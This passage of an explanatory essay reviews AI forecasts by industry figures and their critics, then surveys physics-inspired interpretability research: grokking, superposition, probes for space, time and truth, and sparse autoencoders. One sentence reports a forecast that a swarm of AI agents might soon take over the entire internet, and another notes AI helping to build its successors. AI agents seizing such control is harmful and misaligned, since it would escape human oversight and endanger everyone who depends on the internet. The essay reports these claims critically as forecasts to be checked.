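| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Missed, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed on Anthropic's figure, though he said only "may" |
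| Roberts, May 2025: AI does tasks of two to three hours | May 2026 | Far too low: METR's figure was at least 16 hours |
| Anthropic, to investors: profitable from 2028 | 2028 | Early: two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026 |

Roberts's one-year forecast was too low even by his own method, because a seven-month doubling time gives 3.3 hours after a year. The profit that Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* is harder to interpret. Amodei had told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because customers then use the compute it had meant for research. By that account, the profit means Amodei's own demand forecast was too low.

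The forecasts about what models could do erred in both directions, and the clearest failure was in predicting how quickly people would use them. Patel noticed this in the 2023 forecast. He agreed that models could now hold the conversation it described, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate much of office work, and it had not.

### Expert panels and critics

The physicists look better beside some other forecasters, because people who extended trend lines predicted benchmark results better than people who expected progress to slow. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters) about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the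 median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute has also reported that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to substantially underestimate progress.

The 2050 forecast could still be right. Benchmarks test whether more compute makes models more capable, but the institute's definition of AGI also requires models to do whole jobs reliably, which the physicists have a poorer record of predicting. A forecaster could consistently underestimate test scores and yet be correct about employment.

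The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Amodei's figures show how rising costs could cause this. He told Patel that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that figure each year, which gives about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 to $4.5 trillion annually. He agreed that compute can't keep tripling each year when the economy can't grow that fast. If funding runs short before powerful AI arrives, the trend that supports forecasts of it by 2028 will weaken.

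In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025), who works at METR, asked how much later AI would manage a month-long task if the growth of compute slowed around 2028. Amodei's figures allow a rough answer. In 2025 he said that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year, while better methods cut the cost of a given quality by a factor of four. Together these multiply effective compute by about 40 a year. If spending stopped growing and methods kept improving, the factor would be 4, and effective compute would double at about 38 per cent of its former rate. A four-month doubling time for task length would become nearly eleven months. It might become longer still, since researchers need compute to find better methods.

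Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Marcus and Amodei disagree about what the next few years will bring, so Amodei could accept Marcus's view of the current model without giving up his forecast. Amodei told Patel early in the year that he did not believe "we're basically at AGI", and that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed.

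The technology writer Ramez Naam made a more damaging point in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), where he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. In the same month Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, driven mainly by AI's growing ability to build its successors. Amodei's evidence comes largely from inside the laboratories, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported similar doubts about Anthropic's claims. Faster internal work might take months to appear in public tests, so Naam has not refuted Amodei, but if the speedup is real, outsiders should be able to see it soon. Amodei also wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, a forecast that can be checked between March and September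 2027.

### Money, or a habit of mind

Forecasters who run AI companies profit when other people believe them. Kaplan co-owned a company worth $180 billion when he spoke to the Guardian. Roberts gave his talk at an event run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and described OpenAI's plan to raise $500 billion for more compute. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a share sale by September 2026. According to Karpf, the company was also telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Warnings can also serve as advertising. Quartz read the January 2026 essay partly as a "positioning statement", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's call for a slowdown,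 though he took the call at face value.

If commercial interest explained the forecasts, most of the errors should favour the companies. The error about code did, and so did the way Amodei judged it. But Roberts's nine-year forecast was too slow, and the profit came earlier than Anthropic had promised. Amodei and Kaplan also held their view when models cost a few thousand dollars to train and there was little to sell. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission several times, and in 2025 he gave the example of delaying the first version of Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out. The evidence for this comes mainly from him. Commercial interest probably does more to explain how these people describe the results afterwards than why they expect rapid progress.

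The other obvious explanation is a habit of extending trend lines, but people without physics training do this too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who studied philosophy, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Douthat (2025) interviewed him in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and Kaplan mentioned the scenario in his talk as an example of where the trend might lead. Kokotajlo and Kaplan both used a graph drawn by METR's staff.

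Amodei is also less purely a physicist than his doctorate suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that he had started his career as a biologist who hoped to find better treatments for disease. He traces his belief in scaling to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017, which held that clever techniques matter little compared with a few factors, such as raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that can keep scaling. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, made a very similar argument two years later in "The Bitter Lesson". According to Patel, Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. People can therefore believe in scaling without training in physics, and two people who share that belief can reach opposite conclusions about current models.

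Kaplan's background in physics may explain how confident he is better than it explains what he predicts. He told his audience that the trends in AI were "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy", and that a trend that holds over many orders of magnitude will probably continue to hold for a long time. When an experiment disagrees with a well-established law of physics, physicists are usually right to check the equipment first, because such laws have passed many independent tests and theory often predicts where they should fail. Kaplan applies this rule to trend lines that no agreed theory explains, and that his own group had to correct within a year by adding a floor.

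## Toy models of neural networks

Some physicists shrank the network and its task until they could hope to understand both completely, unlike Kaplan and Roberts, who extended trend lines without needing to know what happens inside a model. The physicists who built these small models, and their colleagues, learned most from two puzzles: a sudden improvement late in training, called grokking, and a way of storing information, called superposition.

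### The late jump

Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022, after training small Transformers on tasks such as modular addition. In modular addition, sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on examples they had not seen. Much later in training, their accuracy on the unseen examples rose sharply.

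Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, built a simpler system that behaved the same way. All six researchers, including Michaud and Tegmark, worked in MIT's physics department. In their toy model, each number has an adjustable position in space. The network adds the positions of two numbers, and its decoder turns the sum into an answer.

Suppose the training examples include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and outputs 14. The network then gets the unseen sum right because of how it has arranged the numbers. In ordinary addition, the positions of any two pairs with the same sum add up to the same point if the numbers are equally spaced along a straight line.

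The effective theory leaves out the decoder and follows only the positions, as if they were particles acting on one another. It assumes that they move so as to reduce this quantity, where *E* is a position:

effective loss = average of |*E*_i + *E*_j − *E*_m − *E*_n|² / sum of all |*E*_k|²

The average is over pairs of training examples with the same answer, so that *i* + *j* = *m* + *n*. Any departure from even spacing shrinks exponentially under this rule, and the departure that shrinks most slowly determines how long the network takes to generalise.

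The theory also predicts how much training data the network needs. The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 pairs if order does not matter. A training set gives as many equations for the positions as it has pairs, minus the number of different totals among them. Eight equations are enough to fix the ten positions, because the whole line can be shifted or stretched without harm. A random 40 per cent of the pairs is 22 pairs, which have 13 or 14 different totals on average and so give eight or nine equations, just about enough. The full calculation by Liu and colleagues also puts the threshold near 40 per cent, and the networks they trained changed behaviour at about the same point. The theory predicted that networks would generalise faster with more data, and they did, though the predicted times matched only roughly. This is a better result than theories of scaling have achieved, because nobody had to fit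 the threshold, but it concerns a network that only adds numbers below ten.

### Phases of learning

Liu and colleagues then trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the parameters and so discourages memorising. They sorted the results into four phases and drew them on a map, as physicists do for ice, water and steam:

| Phase | Over 90% on training examples within 100,000 steps | Over 90% on unseen examples within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two under 1,000 steps |
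|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

On these maps, grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues concluded that it was probably a symptom of badly chosen settings. In a Transformer that learned addition modulo 53, they eliminated it by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, which brought the time to generalise below 1,000 steps. They also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by adjusting the settings the other way.

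These phases are defined more loosely than those in physics, because they depend on how long the experimenter trains the network. Liu and colleagues stopped at step 100,000, so a network that would generalise at step 150,000 counts as memorising. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used the same four names with different cut-offs, for networks trained to raise one number to the power of another modulo *m*. As *m* rose from 97 to 1,997, memorisation shrank and then disappeared from the map, comprehension spread, and grokking appeared mainly in between. The map is useful for choosing settings, but its borders depend on the task and on how the phases are defined.

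### What the network had learned

The effective theory explains when a network will generalise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network does after it generalises. The team included independent researchers and members of the University of California, Berkeley. Their work was more like dissection than theoretical physics, which fits Kaplan's comparison of interpretability with biology.

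They trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. The network had placed the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency *k*, the number *a* sits *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn from the start. To add *a* and *b*, the network adds their angles, using the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. Each possible answer *c* gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*, which is 1 when *c* is right.

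One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 112/113 of a turn, so it scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they deleted every part of its output that did not belong to the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the deleted parts had been noise. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

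They then followed the same frequencies through training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples and did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the circular method grew steadily while accuracy on unseen examples barely moved. Accuracy jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger parameters than the circular method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise attributes the network's performance to two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore follow a long, gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues admitted, however, that their measurements could not predict when the jump would come and required much manual work and knowledge of the finished algorithm.

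### One task, several algorithms

Ziming Liu and Tegmark, who had both worked on the 2022 theory, helped show that networks do not always learn the circular method in that form. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had an ordinary attention layer, the part of a Transformer that sets how much weight each token gets, while others had constant attention. The networks with ordinary attention added angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. This requires multiplying the two inputs together, which attention makes possible.

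The networks with constant attention used an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 and the midpoint between 2 and 4 both lie in the direction of 3. The midpoint between 10 and 8 lies towards 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. The network can therefore compute the answer from which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, which requires only absolute values instead of multiplication.

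The Pizza fails on some pairs of numbers. The midpoint between 1 and 7, for example, is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network therefore uses several circles, each of which fails on different pairs. With a single circle, one of the networks got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also found, as expected, that the network's score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's output, against 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

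They next varied the strength of attention gradually between the two designs. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. All of these networks answered every unseen sum correctly, so testing the answers could not have distinguished the methods. Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the networks with one layer had arranged their numbers in circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

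*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than this suggests, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining the circles leaves only one. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Physicists also have to choose how much detail to include when they write down an effective theory.

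Multiplication had seemed messier than addition because earlier analyses found that networks used every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool the researchers used. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Analysis in terms of such exponents showed that the networks use a few clear frequencies and multiply by adding exponents. Liu and colleagues had argued in 2022 that their theory of addition should also cover modular multiplication, and in this respect their toy model was right.

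### Superposition

Many of the units, or neurons, in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks store more features of their input than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

"Toy Models of Superposition" had sixteen authors, from Anthropic and Harvard. They included Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Amodei, the four physics-trained researchers who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper. "Toy Models" lists none of the four as a core research contributor, so it is weak evidence for what physicists achieve on their own.

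The toy network compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them, with any negative result set to zero. The smallest case stores two features in one number. Each feature is independently active with probability *p*. When active, it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The loss is the total squared error.

The network could store the first feature and drop the second. Its only error would then be the second feature's value. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss would be *p*/3.

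It could also store both features with opposite signs, as *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive result means the first feature was active, and a negative one means the second was. If only one is active, the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, which happens with probability *p*², they partly cancel, and each reconstructed value is wrong by the smaller of the two features' values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers is 1/6, and there are two errors, so the loss is *p*² × 2/6, or *p*²/3.

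Storing both is therefore 1/*p* times cheaper. The last column shows another possibility, in which the network stores the sum of the two features and reconstructs each as half of it:

| Probability that a feature is active | Drop one | Store both with opposite signs | Store the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |

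When features are rare, they hardly ever collide, and overlap is almost free. At *p* = 0.01, it cuts the loss a hundredfold.

If errors in the second feature count only a tenth as much, dropping it gives a loss of *p*/30 and overlap gives 0.18*p*², so overlap is better only if *p* is below about 0.18. The two loss curves cross there, and the slope of the lowest loss changes abruptly, which in physics marks a first-order transition such as boiling. Elhage and colleagues drew the resulting phase diagram both from formulas like these and by training networks, and the two versions broadly agreed. It deserves the name "phase diagram" more than the maps of grokking do, because its theoretical borders come from the loss rather than from chosen cut-offs.

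Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case with two features and no bias term, and found that the network stores the sum of the two features when they are common and both matter. Elhage and colleagues had not realised that this could happen with unrelated features. Redwood Research repeated many of the experiments and found that the phase diagram looked quite different when they replaced the original activation function, which sets negative values to zero.

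Larger toy networks arranged their features in regular shapes. A network with two dimensions and five features stored two features when all were common, four in opposite pairs when each was absent 80 per cent of the time, and all five as a pentagon when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, triangles and tetrahedra appeared too. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to stay as far apart as possible. Elhage and colleagues also noted a very vague resemblance to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which a measured quantity stays at certain fractional values. They suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and might occur only in their toy model.

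### From the toy to the real network

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016), a philosophy of science paper, distinguishes embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, as the ideal gas belongs to mechanics, from autonomous ones, which do not. It argues that embedded models can, under certain conditions, show how something actually happens, while autonomous models are sometimes best read as showing how it could happen. No confirmed theory of deep learning underlies the grokking models or the superposition model, so by this standard they show only how real networks might work.

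Nguyen (2019) argues more generously in *It's not a game* that a very simple model can represent its target accurately if people interpret it properly, because it gives up precision for generality. On this view, Elhage and colleagues could be right that networks overlap rare features even if no language model contained a pentagon, but someone still has to decide which parts of the toy model to take literally. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, holds that toy models can help people understand which arrangements are possible even if the models do not map accurately onto their targets.

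A sceptic can object that researchers choose these tasks because they can solve them, so success on them is weak evidence about harder ones. The researchers concede much of this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they could study their toy models because they knew the features in advance, which nobody does for a language model. Zhong and colleagues set aside the networks that had not formed circles, so even within modular addition the best-understood networks are a selected minority. Grokking also depends on the task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that it weakened as the number of terms to add rose from two to five. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) calls grokking "an ideal model system" because memorising and generalising are so clearly separate, but that separation may make it a poor guide to tasks that lack it.

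The best defence of toy models is that they help researchers know what to look for in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) looked for circles in a different kind of network, an image generator trained on pictures of numbers, and found that it used the same trigonometric identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricted a network's ability to store answers in forms other than circles, expecting it to skip the long memorising stage, and then tested whether the speed-up on addition carried over to multiplication. Both are real tests, but on the same family of arithmetic problems.

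The evidence for superposition extends to large networks but is less decisive. Elhage and colleagues noted that their toy model fits several facts about such networks. For example, neurons in the later layers of an image classifier, where features are probably rarer, respond to more unrelated things. But researchers already knew about such neurons, and the model was built to explain them. The overlaps that Liu, Liu and Gore measured in real language models in 2025 were a better test, because the toy model had already shown that this quantity matters, though vectors pointing in random directions would also have passed. A stronger test is to recover the overlapping features from a trained language model. Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and researchers have since attempted it with tools called sparse autoencoders.

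## Tegmark's group and the study of real language models

After studying toy networks, Max Tegmark's group at MIT looked for similar structure in language models trained on ordinary text. They trained simple probes on the models' internal activations and used sparse autoencoders to search for features. Two members later helped run a careful test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful.

### How a cosmologist's group came to language models

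Tegmark first became known for his work in cosmology. After his doctorate he worked at a Max Planck institute in Munich and then in Princeton as a Hubble Fellow, according to MIT. His group's early work on neural networks stayed close to physics, and Tegmark lists programs that discover formulas, conserved quantities and hidden symmetries among its applications. The group then studied grokking in networks trained to do addition, and in 2023 it turned to language models. Some of its funding still came from physics, through a US government grant to an institute for AI and fundamental interactions.

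Michaud came to the group from mathematics and Subhash Kantamneni from computer science. Wes Gurnee, who led the first of these studies, had funding from Dimitris Bertsimas, an operations researcher. Samuel Marks, who led the study of truth, worked at Northeastern University. The group's results may therefore look like physics, where they do, more because of Tegmark or the toy models the students had read about than because of the students' schooling.

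### A map inside the model

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called the *activation*. The list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something they already know, such as a city's latitude, and then test the probe on cities they did not use to choose the weights.

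In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Llama-2 and Pythia models and fitted probes to predict each name's location or date. The table gives results for the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction. The last two columns give the share of other names that the probe places closer to a name's true position than it places that name itself, so random guessing would score 0.5.

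| Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
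| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

A more flexible probe did hardly any better than a linear one, so the information is encoded linearly. Larger models gave better maps. The work reflects a physicist's habit of looking for coordinates, a few numbers that locate everything in a large collection.

An accurate probe does not show that the model has a map, however. Suppose the model records only which country a place is in. The probe could give the "in France" signal a weight of 46 and the "in Australia" signal a weight of −25, roughly the latitudes of the middles of those countries. It would put Paris and Marseille at the same latitude but still score well over the whole world. The geography would then have come from the researchers, through the latitudes they used to fit the probe.

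To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country, state or century at a time. The error for world places more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry itself and pointed out that a finer hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. Leaving out a block made little difference for dates.

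A model might not use such a map even if it has one. The probe finds a correlation between activations and the world, but the model may compute its answers from something else that is correlated with both. To test whether the model uses an activation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with one neuron that tracked release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model. When they forced it to different values, the model changed its answer about the decade in which a song, film or book had appeared. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron, but only for one neuron and one kind of question. They conjectured, but did not show, that such maps belong to a model of the world that the system reasons with.

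Long before Gurnee and Tegmark's work, researchers had recovered rough maps from word statistics, because texts tend to mention neighbouring places together. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that these studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their own maps are much better, but the earlier work makes it less surprising that a system trained on text contains a map.

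### A direction for truth

Other researchers had trained probes to tell whether a model "believes" a statement, but critics, including Levinstein and Herrmann, had found that some of these probes failed on sentences containing "not". To deal with such failures, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of simple statements saying that a city is in a country, that a Spanish word has a certain meaning, or that one number is larger than another, along with the negations of some of these. In the larger Llama-2 models, true and false statements separated clearly when plotted along the two directions in which the activations varied most.

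Marks and Tegmark also had to rule out that the probe was detecting likely text rather than truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes they trained on likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. By contrast, probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the two larger models.

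The causal test was stricter. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labelled genuinely true ones. They compared logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, with a simpler method that takes the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. These are results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

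| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but one method's direction changed the model's answers far more than the other's. This is the clearest example in the group's work that accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a model uses. Most of the difference in effect disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

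The last row weakens the claim that the direction represents truth, since a direction taken from text without facts also worked fairly well. Marks and Tegmark suggested this was because truth and probability are closely correlated (0.95) for the Spanish statements. They also conceded Levinstein and Herrmann's point that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

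Training probes on statements together with their opposites resembles a common laboratory technique, reversing a magnetic field and comparing the two readings to cancel an unwanted effect. Features that go with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other tend to cancel. Adding opposites helped with statements about cities. With number comparisons, it made the probes more accurate but, in the 13-billion-parameter model, reduced their causal effect. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

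In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues later showed one way such a direction can arise. They trained a one-layer toy Transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorised facts and much later learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict later tokens. On this account, the model may be tracking whether a text is reliable, which is close to truth but would be a poor guide when a reliable source is wrong.

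### Sparse autoencoders and the days of the week

A probe can find only what the researcher already has labels for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches without labels. It is a small extra network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that are not. Each entry in the list has its own fixed direction, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of a few directions. Training minimises

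rebuilding error + λ × number of entries in use

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages using many entries. If language models use superposition, the entries should correspond to the overlapping features. One entry that researchers found in Google's Gemma 2 model, for instance, responds to mentions of living rooms.

Most people who used this method assumed that each concept had a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The days of the week repeat in order, so they fit naturally on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Rebuilding points on a circle from only two directions would keep both in use nearly all the time, which the penalty discourages, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions spread around the circle instead. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions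 and checked whether each group formed a shape that could not be split into simpler independent parts. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

They then asked models questions such as what day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 of 144. Both had only trivial accuracy when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle in a model doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

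In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day and replaced the rest of it with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire layer from a question about that other day. The circle the autoencoder found worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the questions, and transferred better to neighbouring layers.

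The physics idea behind this result is symmetry. Adding seven days leaves the weekday unchanged, so Engels and colleagues knew to look for a circle. They found little beyond such calendar circles, and did not know whether the models contained few other shapes or their method had missed them.

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". Other researchers objected that a circle still lies in a plane that a linear probe can read. Engels and colleagues agreed and changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

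A more serious objection came in October 2026. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with explicit clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. If the ring worked as a clock, midnight would lie halfway between two days, about 26 degrees from each. They found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring barely changed the model's predicted hour, while an equally large change off the ring moved it by one to two hours. In almost 50,000 excerpts of natural text, weekdays formed seven separate clusters with nothing in between.

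Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the plain weekdays formed clusters with gaps between them, and their definition of a feature did not require continuity. The new evidence therefore refutes the claim about continuous time, but not the finding that the weekdays are arranged in calendar order or the results of the swapping experiments. Gupta and colleagues also cite recent work in which models arranged cyclic concepts in a circle but did not use the circle to compute, which is a reason to repeat the swapping experiments for each new shape.

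### Adding on several clocks

The circles found in toy networks that add numbers raised the question of whether large models also use circles to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into repeating waves, and found that GPT-J's activations repeated strongly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens. They also found a component that grows steadily with the number. Combining this linear component with the circular ones gives a helix, which they described with nine quantities for each number: its size, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods.

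To add 27 and 58, a model could add angles. On the clock with period 10, 27 is at 7 tenths of a turn and 58 is at 8 tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the clock with period 100, they make 85 hundredths of a turn. The steadily growing component makes it possible to distinguish 85 from 185, which have the same position on all four clocks.

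Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description by inserting the fitted helix for one number into GPT-J while it worked on another sum. They measured how far this raised the model's score for the first number's answer:

| What they inserted | Rise in score for *a* + *b* | Rise in score for *a* × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| The helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| The same number of directions of greatest variation | 6.13 | 6.65 |
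| A polynomial of the same size | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, a helix described by nine numbers had 86 per cent of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect. For multiplication by 1.5, division and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so the models probably also store other information about numbers.

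Of the group's results, this one most resembles physics, because it uses Fourier analysis and reduces thousands of numbers to nine. The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark found which layers of GPT-J turn the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, but they could not show that these layers use the trigonometric identities. They acknowledge this, and note that the sum's helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

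Nikankin and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that models instead do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb held in particular neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark allowed that the clock might be one of several methods. The two accounts may partly overlap, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could count either as a rule of thumb or as part of a clock.

### The group's test of its own tool

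Engels had used sparse autoencoders to find the circles. A few months after the first version of that work was published, he and Kantamneni asked whether the method had any practical advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and judging grammar. They trained probes on the ordinary activations of Gemma 2 9B and on the features of sparse autoencoders for that model, then repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B.

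They expected the autoencoders to help most on hard tasks, where examples were few, one answer was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. To keep the comparison fair, in most conditions they picked the best of five ordinary methods using validation data, which were separate from the final test. They then added the autoencoder probe to the options and checked whether the final score rose.

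The overall score did not rise, on average, in any of the conditions. With plenty of good data, the practitioner picked the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the score fell slightly. The living-room entry shows one reason. It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the entry responded to the English words rather than the idea.

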